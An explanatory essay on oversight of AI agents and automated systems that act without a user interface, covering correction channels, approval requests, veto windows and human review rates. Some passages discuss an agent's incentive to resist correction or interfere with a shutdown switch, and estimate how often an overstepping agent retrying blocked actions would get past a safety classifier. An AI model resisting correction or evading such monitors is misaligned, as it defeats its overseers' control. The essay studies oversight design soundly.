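# How people can refuse, undo or redirect AI systems that act without a user interface

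## Systems that act unprompted, and the points where a person can step in

An ambient system is a machine or program that acts in response to an event, a schedule or a sensor reading, without a request from a person. A household thermostat with a motion sensor is a familiar example. Suppose that one afternoon the sensor has detected nobody for an hour. The software classes the house as empty and lowers the target from 21 degrees to 17, and the boiler shuts off. But somebody is asleep upstairs with a fever. That person wakes up cold, without having been asked about the change, and nothing in the bedroom shows what happened.

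AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account, now act unprompted on email too. *Google's New AI Agent Will Do Your Digital Jobs While You Sleep* (Darko, 2026) describes Gemini Spark, an agent that sorts mail automatically. OpenAI launched always-on agents called "dots" on 29 September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the owner is busy elsewhere, a dot reads the owner's connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication; the dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects a new excuse to spread along with such agents, that someone's agent didn't flag a message for them. This mistake is harder to object to than a cold room because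 the recipient never saw the message.

### The loop

Both systems run the same loop of event, decision, action and effect. The event may be a sensor reading, a new message or a set time of day. A fixed rule or a trained model then decides what to do, if anything. The action may be a command to the boiler or moving a message to a folder. Its effect sometimes comes much later. A house takes an hour or more to cool, and a misfiled bill does no damage until its due date passes. The effect can also be the next event, since a colder room produces a new sensor reading and a reply to an automatic email is a new email. An error can therefore go through the loop several times before anybody looks.

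A chatbot does nothing until a person sends it a message. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025), a post on the blog of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, contrasts this with ambient agents, which "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly". Events other than human messages can trigger these agents, and many of them can run at once.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including some that wait for a prompt and some that can start without one. It is based on public information and developers' comments rather than tests. The ordinary chat versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt, so the user can object by typing a sentence in the open chat box. Six of the 30, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI AgentKit, can start on a trigger such as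 a new email or a change in a database, and no human takes part while the task runs.

A system that acts unprompted can still be supervised. The dot that prepared the invoice started on its own but waited for approval. Perplexity's browser agent Comet is the reverse case in the index. It starts only when a user asks, but then gives the user no easy way to steer it until it finishes.

### Where a person can enter

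A correction channel is any way for a person's objection to reach the system and change what it does. Different channels are available at different points in the loop.

A person can step in earliest with a *standing refusal*, a limit set in advance that forbids a kind of action, such as "never below 19 degrees" or "never delete mail", or forbids running in the background at all. It works even while the person is asleep, because it needs nothing from them when the system acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for relying more on this kind of control. Agents take many tiny, low-stakes actions, none of them an obvious moment for a human decision, and a person who reviewed every one would lose the benefit of having the agent. The paper proposes fixing in advance the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*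 (2026) found that some developers already work partly this way, configuring software agents before the first prompt to guard against particular mistakes they expect. The weakness of this approach is that people don't set rules for situations they don't expect, such as coming down with a fever.

A person can step in through two channels between the system's decision and its action. With an *approval request*, the system doesn't act until a person says yes. With a *veto window*, it announces the action and carries it out after a set time unless a person says no. (LangChain's "notify", "question" and "review" patterns are ways for a system to contact a person at about this point.) If nobody answers, an approval request *fails closed*, meaning the system drops the action, while a veto window *fails open*, meaning the action goes ahead. For example, if an email agent drafts forty replies at 3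 a.m. and its owner wakes at 7 a.m., it will have sent none of them if it needs approval, but all of them if it has a one-hour veto window.

Once the system is running, a person can *stop* it, which means halting the whole system rather than one of its actions. Many stops are messages that the system has to read and obey. An *out-of-band stop* works even if the system doesn't read or obey anything, as when someone cuts the power to the boiler or revokes the agent's access to the mail account. Some agents in the index have no documented stop of any kind. Stopping also requires a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave the halted system without further harm. A boiler that can safely stay off in September may burst the pipes if it is off during a January frost.

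After the system acts, a person can *override* it by changing the result by hand while the system keeps running. Turning the thermostat dial back to 21 and dragging a message back into the inbox are both overrides. *Undo* restores the state that held before the action. This is not always possible, since the feverish sleeper can turn the heat back up but cannot undo an afternoon in a cold room. When undo is impossible, a *compensating action* offsets the harm instead, as a refund does for a wrong charge.

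Engineers do not use these words consistently. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applies "override" to any arrangement in which the automation proceeds until a supervisor steps in, possibly after an agreed delay, so the term also covers the veto window. Miller warns that the supervisor may not step in on time, and that stepping in may itself destabilise the system. Both risks exist under either usage.

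The last channel is *learning*, in which a correction changes what the system does next time. If a person only overrides the system on Monday, the same sensor reading can set off the same drop at two on Tuesday. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat this as a separate problem. It calls an agent always-on when information kept from earlier sessions shapes what the agent does now, whether or not it runs every second. That information includes "trigger state", the conditions under which the agent acts unprompted, and reversing one action may leave them unchanged.

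People at different points see different things, so adding more channels does not automatically give them more control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who cannot catch an error in a low-level command because they approve only the high-level plan. Someone might approve "archive the newsletters" without seeing that the filter also matches mail from their child's school.

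### "No user interface" is a matter of degree

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists practical ways for people to intervene when overseeing agents that operate a computer, including previewing the plan, confirming a risky step, and pausing the agent or taking over. All of these need some interface, and ambient systems often have a more limited one, though how limited varies.

A thermostat without a screen may still have a dial that anyone in the room can turn. If a phone app replaces the dial, only people with the app, the password and a connection can change the setting, which leaves out a house guest. A background program may offer no controls and only write a log, which people can read but usually can't use to respond. A *headless* process is the extreme case, because it has no screen, prompt or conversation through which to request or receive a person's input.

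The amount of human control can vary within one product. HubSpot's Breeze agents, a case study in the index, have an interface during set-up, where approval before actions is the default. But agents that start on automatic triggers can run in background workflows without approval. The person who sets up an agent has a good deal of control, but there may be nobody available to approve its actions when it runs.

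An interface is also little help to people who don't look at it or don't know about it. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, the writer gave ChatGPT permission to watch an inbox and then stopped checking email. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes a much more serious case. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system, MCAS, that was not in the manual, and pilots had no training in switching from it to manual control.

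### Two scales of control

Researchers were grading how people and machines divide work long before language models. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. Shneiderman reproduces its ten levels in wording from 2000. The table paraphrases the levels and adds a right-hand column showing what chance each one gives a person to step in.

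| Level | What the computer does | The person's opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval request |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto window |
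| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Correction afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Correction afterwards, for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | Correction afterwards, if word arrives |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | None |

Level 6 is the key threshold for ambient systems, because from there upward a person has to act to prevent something, whereas up to level 5 nothing happens until a person acts. A thermostat that shows its new target on the wall is at about level 8, because people can see the target if they look.

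Levels 7 to 9 of the scale differ only in whether the person is told about an act, and none of them specifies whether the person can reverse it. An agent can also operate at several levels at once, for example by filing mail at level 8 and sending it at level 5. Miller allows for this by granting authority task by task. In one example, a drone needs approval to take off but has full authority over its route to the target.

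Shneiderman objects more fundamentally that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman proposes two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both, as a modern camera does in Shneiderman's view. A thermostat with a dial on the wall supports the point, since it runs unattended all day but lets a person change the setting immediately. However, an airbag acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so human control is limited to designing it beforehand and investigating what happened afterwards.

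For smart homes, *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) uses a shorter scale of four levels, none of which includes a veto window. From most to least automated, the levels are automatic action with little control for the occupant, recommendations, information only, and fully manual operation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A *collaborator* shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and can pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take control directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer*, at level 5, can read activity logs but cannot give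 input or change the agent's course, except by using an emergency off-switch that shuts everything down. Both this scale and Sheridan and Verplank's remain in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites Sheridan and Verplank's levels as the ancestor and adopts Feng and colleagues' roles for its own ratings.

Staufer and colleagues applied the five roles to the agents in their index, placing chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, the platform's AI works at levels 1 to 2 when it helps a person design an agent, but the deployed agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. So as agents move into the background, people tend to move toward the role of observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Their example of high autonomy with low capability for action is an agent that can only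 call a calculator but runs continuously in the background.

Their scheme defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which fits ambient systems awkwardly because these systems act without one. The nearest equivalent is the person who configured the system, perhaps months ago. If someone else installed the thermostat, the person sleeping upstairs has no role on the scale.

### A channel, and a system that heeds it

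A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct, redirect or shut it down without resisting. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the standard definition, from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite default incentives to resist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also gives a broader sense, in which the system helps keep people informed and in control.

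A system can have an incentive to resist correction without malice or fear. *Human Control* (2023) explains that a system is more likely to achieve a long-term objective if it keeps pursuing it. A correction that changes the objective or stops the work therefore counts as a loss when measured against the current objective. A capable agent with the goal of keeping an inbox empty might take that loss into account, though a simple thermostat does not.

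Corrigibility in this sense describes how a system responds to a correction, but a person still needs a way to send one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists the five criteria of Soares and colleagues. The system must carry out the corrective measure when someone presses the switch. It must not try to prevent or cause the press, or influence it through other agents that it controls. It must also behave normally when nobody presses the switch. All five criteria depend on there being a switch. A headless mail agent could meet them in spirit, ready to obey any instruction, and still misfile mail for a month because its owner has nowhere to send one.

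The opposite failure is a switch that the system disregards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the shutdown button as necessary when every other assurance has failed, for instance when the system is ignoring its operators' instructions. A stop command that the agent must read and accept is useless in that case. An out-of-band stop depends less on the system's cooperation, though a capable agent could still try to keep anyone from using it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes corrigible goals as ones that "allow changes requested through designated channels". This requires somebody to build the channel and the system to have goals that don't lead it to interfere with that channel.

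The two requirements can also conflict with the reason for running a system unattended. According to the DeepMind document, corrigibility is clearly desirable at present but may come to trade off against the wish to deploy agents autonomously. A headless agent that paused for guidance whenever it was in doubt would stay paused, because nobody would be there to answer.

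## How people find out that the system has acted

To override, undo or stop a system's action, a person must first know that something has happened. A veto window works only if the person sees the announcement, and even a standing refusal is easier to write after the person has noticed the unwanted act once.

Someone asleep with a fever when an AI system turns down the heating could find out in several ways. They may notice that the room is cold, the boiler has gone quiet or the thermostat shows a new number. They may get a message on their phone, or see the change in the thermostat app if it keeps a history of settings. Otherwise, they may work it out the next morning because their fever is worse. These ways of finding out require very different amounts of attention, and each misses some kinds of action.

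### Feeling the effect

People can feel a change in room temperature without watching for it, but this takes time, and smaller changes take longer. Kane and Sharma (2019), at Northeastern University, measured the delay in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, using records that owners of ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. They focused on about 1,400 single-occupant homes so that one person's corrections would not mix with another's. For each manual change to the target temperature, they recorded its size and the time since the previous change. They kept only intervals of up to two hours in which motion sensors suggested that somebody had been home throughout.

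Half of the 8°F (about 4.4°C) corrections came within 15 minutes. For 2°F (about 1.1°C) corrections, the median wait was just under 30 minutes. The figures were nearly the same for the full set of roughly 27,000 homes. For heating, Kane and Sharma fitted the median wait in hours as 0.58 × e^(−0.074d), where d is the size of the correction in °F, so each extra degree shortens the wait by about 7%.

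The analysis behind these numbers measures the size of the person's own correction, as a rough stand-in for discomfort. Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, repeats the analysis but summarises the results as responses to thermostat changes of 8°F and 2°F, which is easy to misread. Some people wrongly believe that a higher setting heats a room faster, so they may turn the dial further because they are impatient rather than because they are colder. Over half of the corrections also followed a setting that the same person had chosen earlier, so much of the data describes people revising their own choices rather than the machine's.

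The sample is also limited to changes that somebody corrected within two hours. This is probably why the fitted formula still gives a wait of 35 minutes at d = 0, where there is no change to correct.

If the size of a correction is a fair guide to the size of the change behind it, a small change lasts about twice as long as a large one before anyone corrects it. The true gap is probably wider, because the figures leave out people who never notice a small change. Sharma's later work is somewhat reassuring. It proposes that discomfort builds up over time until the person acts, so even mild cold could eventually prompt a correction. On data from 634 thermostats, models based on this theory were better than two rivals at ranking moments by how likely an override was. On a second measure, which scores yes-or-no predictions, all three did about equally well.

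People also correct the thermostat before they can have felt much difference. About 24% of the corrections in the single-occupant homes came within ten minutes of the change, and Kane and Sharma attribute these to occupants who expected the change, or who saw or heard the thermostat make it. Somebody standing in the hall can easily glance at the dial, but somebody asleep upstairs or at work can't, and a visitor who sees 17 degrees on the display can't tell that it showed 21 an hour ago.

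People cannot see, hear or feel many of the things software agents do. A background program can delete one file or ten thousand, or copy a client list to an outside server, without changing anything on the screen.

Designers can add a sound or other sensation to events that people would otherwise not notice. Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, describe a system at Apple that played sounds whenever other users opened the public folders on a person's hard drive. People had shared these folders voluntarily and knew that others could open them, but some were disturbed to learn how often strangers did.

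### Messages that people miss or stop reading

A notification can report any act, including one that nobody could feel, but each one interrupts the person and works only if they see it. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes a test of thermostats that responded automatically to electricity prices in 63 Californian homes. Participants received an email a week before each test period, and the thermostat makers' apps announced each change. Researchers from UC Davis then interviewed nine participants. None of the interviewed users of one brand reported seeing the notices in the app or on the device, and users of the other brand had seen only those in the app. Nine interviews are too few to establish how often people miss notices, but they show that a system can send its notices correctly and still leave people uninformed.

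Sending more notices may not help. In one test in May 2025, the software sent a new setting every hour, and participants received up to seven notices in a single control period. More thermostats rejected the signals in this test than in any other, which Bourg and colleagues attribute partly to notification fatigue. The evidence for fatigue is thin, because this brand of thermostat rejected a signal only when it was not in cooling mode. Rejections were generally more common in cooler weather, so in May people may not have needed their air conditioning yet.

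Fatigue of this kind is familiar in hospitals, where nurses and doctors hear so many alarms that they respond less to each one. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026), in *Equanimity in HRI*, draw on this in their guidelines for household robots. They would not let people switch off critical alerts, such as a gas leak warning, but would let them choose whether to hear about lesser matters, such as lights left on. For routine status they prefer unobtrusive cues, such as a small light on the robot, although these are easy to miss. They have not tested the guidelines as a whole.

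### A loud alert during a heatwave

Better evidence on repeated messages comes from California. *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) examines ten days of extreme heat there, from 31 August to 9 September 2022. Each day the grid operator issued a Flex Alert, a public request to save electricity, usually between 4 and 9 p.m. It posted these requests on social media and sent emails and texts only to people who had subscribed. At 5:48 p.m. on 6 September, the state's emergency office sent an alert to 27 million mobile phones, warning of possible power cuts and asking people to reduce nonessential use if their health allowed.

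Some households had also enrolled in programmes with *demand-response events*, periods when a utility remotely changes customers' thermostats to reduce load on the grid. Members receive money for the savings and can override the change. The researchers had ecobee data from 3,274 of these households, 5,180 other Californian households, and 3,706 households in four neighbouring states for comparison. They estimated the effect of the alerts by comparing changes in Californian thermostat settings with changes in the other states, after allowing for weather and each household's usual pattern.

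The routine requests had little effect. Households without remote control raised their cooling targets by about 0.1°F during peak hours on the first two days, and the effect was gone after the third day. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people became habituated and responded less as the message was repeated. They also note that September 3 began the Labor Day weekend, when more people were at home and perhaps less willing to put up with the heat. After the phone alert, the peak-hour effect rose to about 0.4°F, and it reached about 0.5°F by the last day. There was only one alert, followed by three more days, so we can't tell from it how people would respond to a fifth. They advise saving such alerts for critical conditions.

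The alert changed how people in enrolled households responded to the system's decisions. A demand-response event raised their cooling target by an average of 0.36°F before the alert and 1.07°F after it. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of this increase to fewer overrides. They tracked whether a thermostat was "on hold", meaning that a manual setting had suspended the automatic one. Enrolled households were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a hold in place during an event before the alert, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 5 points less likely after it.

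The paper describes override behaviour as having "declined sharply", which is a little strong. The two estimates have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.7 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The events also differed in length. The first lasted 15 minutes, although the analysis counts the whole hour as affected, while those on 6 and 7 September ran for nearly five hours. Some of the tripling may come from these differences.

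Still, the direction matters for anyone who counts overrides to judge whether people accept a system. If people left the automatic settings alone only because they hadn't noticed them, a message to every phone in the state should have produced more overrides. It seems to have produced fewer. So a low override rate can mean that people know about the change and agree with it, as well as that they have no idea it happened, and the rate alone can't tell an operator which. (How often people override in ordinary use is a separate matter, and a later section covers it.)

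The alert also included a reason and a request for help, but nothing about what any particular thermostat had just done. The Californian result is therefore evidence that people tolerate an automatic change better when they understand its purpose. It remains unclear whether they would tolerate the change equally well if they received only the message "your target is now 80°F".

Households outside the programmes kept their cooling targets about 0.4°F higher for almost two weeks after the last Flex Alert, even though indoor temperatures had returned to normal. Anderson and colleagues suspect inattention. People had apparently forgotten a setting they had changed themselves, when nothing about the room's temperature reminded them of it.

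### Logs and late discoveries

A log takes no effort from people until they read it, but interpreting it can be a lot of work. The thermostat records behind Kane and Sharma's study are an example. Each entry is a five-minute average, so when an occupant changed the setting partway through, the entry showed a temperature that nobody had chosen. The researchers had to estimate the real setting, which few people would do to find out why their bedroom was cold.

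Logs also repeat the errors of the sensors that feed them. According to a test that Kane and Sharma cite, when someone is present, motion sensors like the ones in these homes detect them only about a third of the time, and the researchers had to fill in gaps of up to 30 minutes. If the feverish sleeper opened the app's history, it might correctly show that the system acted to save heat but wrongly give an empty house as the reason.

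Otherwise people find out from the consequences, which can be pleasant. One participant in Bourg and colleagues' study noticed lower energy bills after getting the new thermostat. Bellotti and Edwards describe a less pleasant case, a research system called PEPYS that recorded what people were doing around their laboratory and often guessed wrong, without giving them any feedback. One of the two authors discovered that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

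People who find out only when a problem appears don't have to monitor the system beforehand, but by then the damage may be impossible to repair. They also have to identify the right cause. Someone charged a late fee because an email agent misfiled a bill can easily think they forgot to pay it, and if they blame themselves, they have no reason to correct the agent.

### Systems that show what they are doing

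Bellotti and Edwards wanted designers to build in ways for people to find out what a system is doing, rather than leave it to luck. They said a system that acts on its own inferences must be able to show people what information it has, where that information comes from and what it is doing as a result. A thermostat that followed this rule might display "no movement for an hour, house assumed empty, target lowered to 17". Someone who had been asleep in the house could then see that the thermostat had wrongly assumed it was empty because the sensor didn't detect them lying still. Displaying just the target temperature also helps, because a person in a hot room can then tell whether the setting is wrong or the air conditioner is broken.

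They want systems to give people feedback before, during and after an act, much as a desktop computer shows a confirmation box, then a progress bar, then the file in its new folder. They argue that people need this feedback because sensors can detect so little about them. A thermostat can measure the temperature, but it can't detect that the owner has just come back from a run and finds the usual setting too warm. Only the owner can supply that information, and only if they know what the system is about to do.

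One obstacle is the way engineers build such systems. Bellotti and Edwards were replying to a proposal for reusable components, in which one piece of software interprets the sensor data and another takes the action. The second piece may receive only the conclusion "house empty", so it has no reasons to show a person who asks why it acted. They accept that constant explanations and questions would be a nuisance. They propose that the system act when there is only slight doubt about what the person wants, if the person can easily correct it, but ask first when there is more doubt. The essay argues from cases like PEPYS and the automatic corrections in Microsoft Word, and it includes no experiment.

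Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, address the same problem for AI agents that work in the background while their owner does something else. They propose giving each task a lasting place where the owner can glance at it at any time, instead of reading a stream of messages or searching through an old conversation. The software keeps each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. A person can *delegate* by stating or revising the goal in words, *adjust* the task with a button or slider, or *check* it by reading the current state without giving an instruction. If the agent can't establish the current state, the interface should show that too.

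The desktop prototype Orvlet shows each running task in a small label at the edge of the screen. The label becomes half transparent after three seconds without use and solid again when the pointer reaches it. Opening it brings up a card with more detail and controls. If the agent needs an answer while its conversation is closed, the question stays at the edge until the person reads or dismisses it.

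Jin and colleagues report no user study or measurements. They describe four scenarios: playing music, showing two time zones with a countdown, counting a software project's stars on GitHub, and comparing share prices. There is no evidence yet on how often people would look at a faded label or how quickly they would spot a mistake there. Jin and colleagues note that grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one, and that a person who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want fewer of them. An agent that learned to send fewer messages whenever some were ignored could tell its owner less and less.

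Checking is also easier in all of these scenarios than it would be with an ambient system, because the person asked for the task and knows that it exists. Somebody who started the music will look for the music label. A program that starts on a sensor reading or an incoming email has to alert someone who isn't expecting it and may not have a screen in front of them.

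## Approval requests and veto windows

A person who is alerted before a system acts can still stop it. An email agent that uses approval requests holds its draft reply to a client until its owner approves it, while one with a veto window starts a timer and sends the reply when time runs out unless the owner cancels. An owner who answers promptly gets much the same result from both designs. If the owner doesn't answer, only the agent with the veto window sends the reply. This difference matters most for ambient systems, which may act while their owner is driving, asleep or unaware that they are running.

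### What silence means

Chase describes three patterns for contacting a person, using an email assistant as the example. In *notify*, the assistant flags something it cannot act on, such as a contract waiting for a signature. In *question*, it asks for information it lacks, such as whether its owner wants to go to a conference. In *review*, it has drafted something risky, such as an outgoing email, and its owner can approve the draft, edit it or explain what to change. All three patterns fail closed. If the owner ignores the messages, the contract stays unsigned, the conference invitation stays unanswered and the email stays unsent.

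Approval requests usually create a backlog. LangChain first sent its requests through Slack, a workplace chat service, where unanswered ones piled up and were easy to lose. It then built a separate "agent inbox" that lists every open request.

Apache Airflow, an open-source program for running scheduled jobs, can treat a reviewer's silence as either approval or rejection. A job's author can insert a step that stops and offers a reviewer two options, Approve and Reject. The author can also set a time limit and a default option, which Airflow takes if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. A default of Reject cancels the steps that follow, while a default of Approve lets them go ahead, which makes the step a veto window. The reviewer has the same two options either way, so they need to know how the author set up the step to know what ignoring the request will do.

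Airflow is stricter with AI agents. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, a reviewer can approve an agent's output, reject it or request changes, and the task fails if the time limit passes first. A timeout counts as an ordinary failure, so a job with automatic retries may trigger another review request. Without a time limit, the task waits indefinitely. In recent versions, a waiting task doesn't take up a processing slot.

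A refusal by timeout also carries less information than a refusal by a person. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, catalogues design decisions for the software around a language model, and objects to timeouts because the software then answers for the person. Joshi's rule is that the software may send a reminder while it is running but never answers an open request automatically. Joshi noted the behaviour of five other programs, without recording their versions, and four of them wait indefinitely. Joshi also wants every refusal to name its source, such as the person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask. An agent that receives only the word "denied" can't tell a considered objection from an unread message, and it may retry or look for a way around the refusal.

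*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that an agent waiting for approval store the whole pending action, go on with other tasks, and resume from exactly the same point once somebody approves. This guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but the situation may have changed in the meantime. If the agent drafts a reply to a client at 3 a.m., the client writes again at 5 and the owner approves the draft at 7, the owner has approved an answer to an outdated question. Time-sensitive approval requests need an expiry time or a fresh check just before the action runs.

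### When nobody is there to ask

Joshi notes that an approval request will wait forever if nobody is there to answer it, and proposes that a headless program immediately refuse any action that would need a person's approval. To do this, the program has to check whether anyone is present for each run. If one message from the owner on Monday marks the whole conversation as attended, a scheduled run on Tuesday night will stop and wait for a reply while the owner is asleep.

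Test environments are beginning to include times when the user is unavailable. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes one in which a simulated user has scheduled sleep and other periods away. Messages sent during those periods don't arrive, and approval requests get no decision.

Coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer, now commonly refuse actions that need approval when no one is there to give it. Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for its Gemini CLI agent, states that an "ask the user" rule becomes a denial when the program runs without a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that Claude Code, when run non-interactively with no permission mode set, denies any action that needs approval unless its operator has arranged approval in advance.

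A program can also fail open by accident. ConnectOnion's *No Dialog Is Not Approval* (2026) describes such a case in a framework for building agents. Its approval step was supposed to open a dialog box, but when there was no screen, the step finished and the agent carried on. These runs also skipped the automatic checks on which files a command touched and what it did to them, because those checks ran only when a dialog was possible. ConnectOnion now runs the same checks with or without a screen. When there is no screen, it refuses only the actions it would otherwise ask about, so an unattended agent can still read files and make reversible edits.

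It is less obvious what a headless agent should do after a refusal. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program originally stopped the agent after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and turned to the user. In a headless run there was no user to turn to, so it ended the process.

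Anthropic has since changed this. A headless run that reaches either limit now continues, but without running the blocked action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, in which case ending an overnight job would discard good work because of false alarms.

The original rule protected against an agent that keeps trying by allowing at most three blocked attempts in a row, a limit that headless runs no longer have. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If each new attempt had a separate 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time, and within ten about 84%. The true figures would probably rise more slowly, because repeated attempts at the same thing are similar and the classifier is likely to classify them alike.

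### How likely a veto window is to catch a mistake

For a veto window to stop a bad act, the person has to notice the announcement, recognise the act as bad, and object before the timer runs out. The chance of catching it is therefore

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(recognise it as bad) × P(respond in time),

where each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves. Suppose 80% of owners notice the announcement, and half of those see that the act is wrong. Suppose also that the median owner takes 15 minutes to respond, and that delays follow an exponential distribution, so an owner who hasn't responded yet has the same chance of responding in the next minute, however long it has been. The chance of a response within *w* minutes is then 1 − 2^(−w/15).

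| Length of window | Chance of responding in time | Chance of catching the bad act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 15 minutes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 60 minutes | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With a five-minute veto window, people catch about one bad act in twelve. Extending the window to half an hour helps a great deal, but extending it to an hour adds little more, because people can catch at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of bad acts, however long the window. Catching more than that requires a clearer announcement or one that more people see.

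With the same owners, an approval request without a time limit lets 40% of bad acts through, compared with 70% for the half-hour veto window, because a bad act goes ahead only if the owner notices the request and wrongly approves it. But the request also blocks every useful act for the 20% of owners who never notice it, whereas a veto window would let all of those acts through.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that an owner is equally likely to respond in each coming minute. An owner asleep at 3 a.m. is unlikely to respond soon, so a 30-minute window that opens then will catch almost no objections. The chance that an owner notices the announcement can also be far below 80%, as it was for some thermostat users in Bourg and colleagues' trial. A designer could start the timer only when the owner opens the announcement. That would deal with sleep and missed messages, but the system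 would again have to wait for a person to open the message.

### What people approve when the question is on the screen

The middle term, recognising a bad act, is the hardest to estimate. The largest test of it comes from Anthropic, which was deciding whether to make auto mode the default setting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

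One plausible reason for the gap is that a plan is written in plain language and arrives once per task, while the prompts show commands and arrive by the dozen. The two rates also measure different things. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and invites the user to request changes, so many of these rejections may be ordinary editing.

Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

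Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse, they would have caught 943. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands that came later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people rather than following the same people as they tired.

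These numbers may not apply in other settings. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people guarding their own files might read more carefully. Anthropic was also studying its own product, shortly before making it the default. Everyone in the study had the prompt on a screen in front of them and had to answer it before continuing, so 13.6% is optimistic for an ambient system, where the other two terms of the formula reduce it further. Using 13.6% instead of 0.5 in the earlier illustration lowers the figure for the half-hour window from 30% to about 8%.

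Automatic checks can also be unreliable when a request is ambiguous. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the checkers in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The checkers approved far fewer when the request included explicit limits.

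Other evidence suggests that people check less carefully as they approve more requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by AI agents and found that approvals rose over time while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also the ones whose comments fell most. But it can't fully separate habituation from the possibility that reviewers had learned, correctly, that the code was good.

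The wording of approval requests matters as well as how often they appear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is common, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Frequent prompts can therefore lead people to turn them off and lose the chance to refuse an action before it happens.

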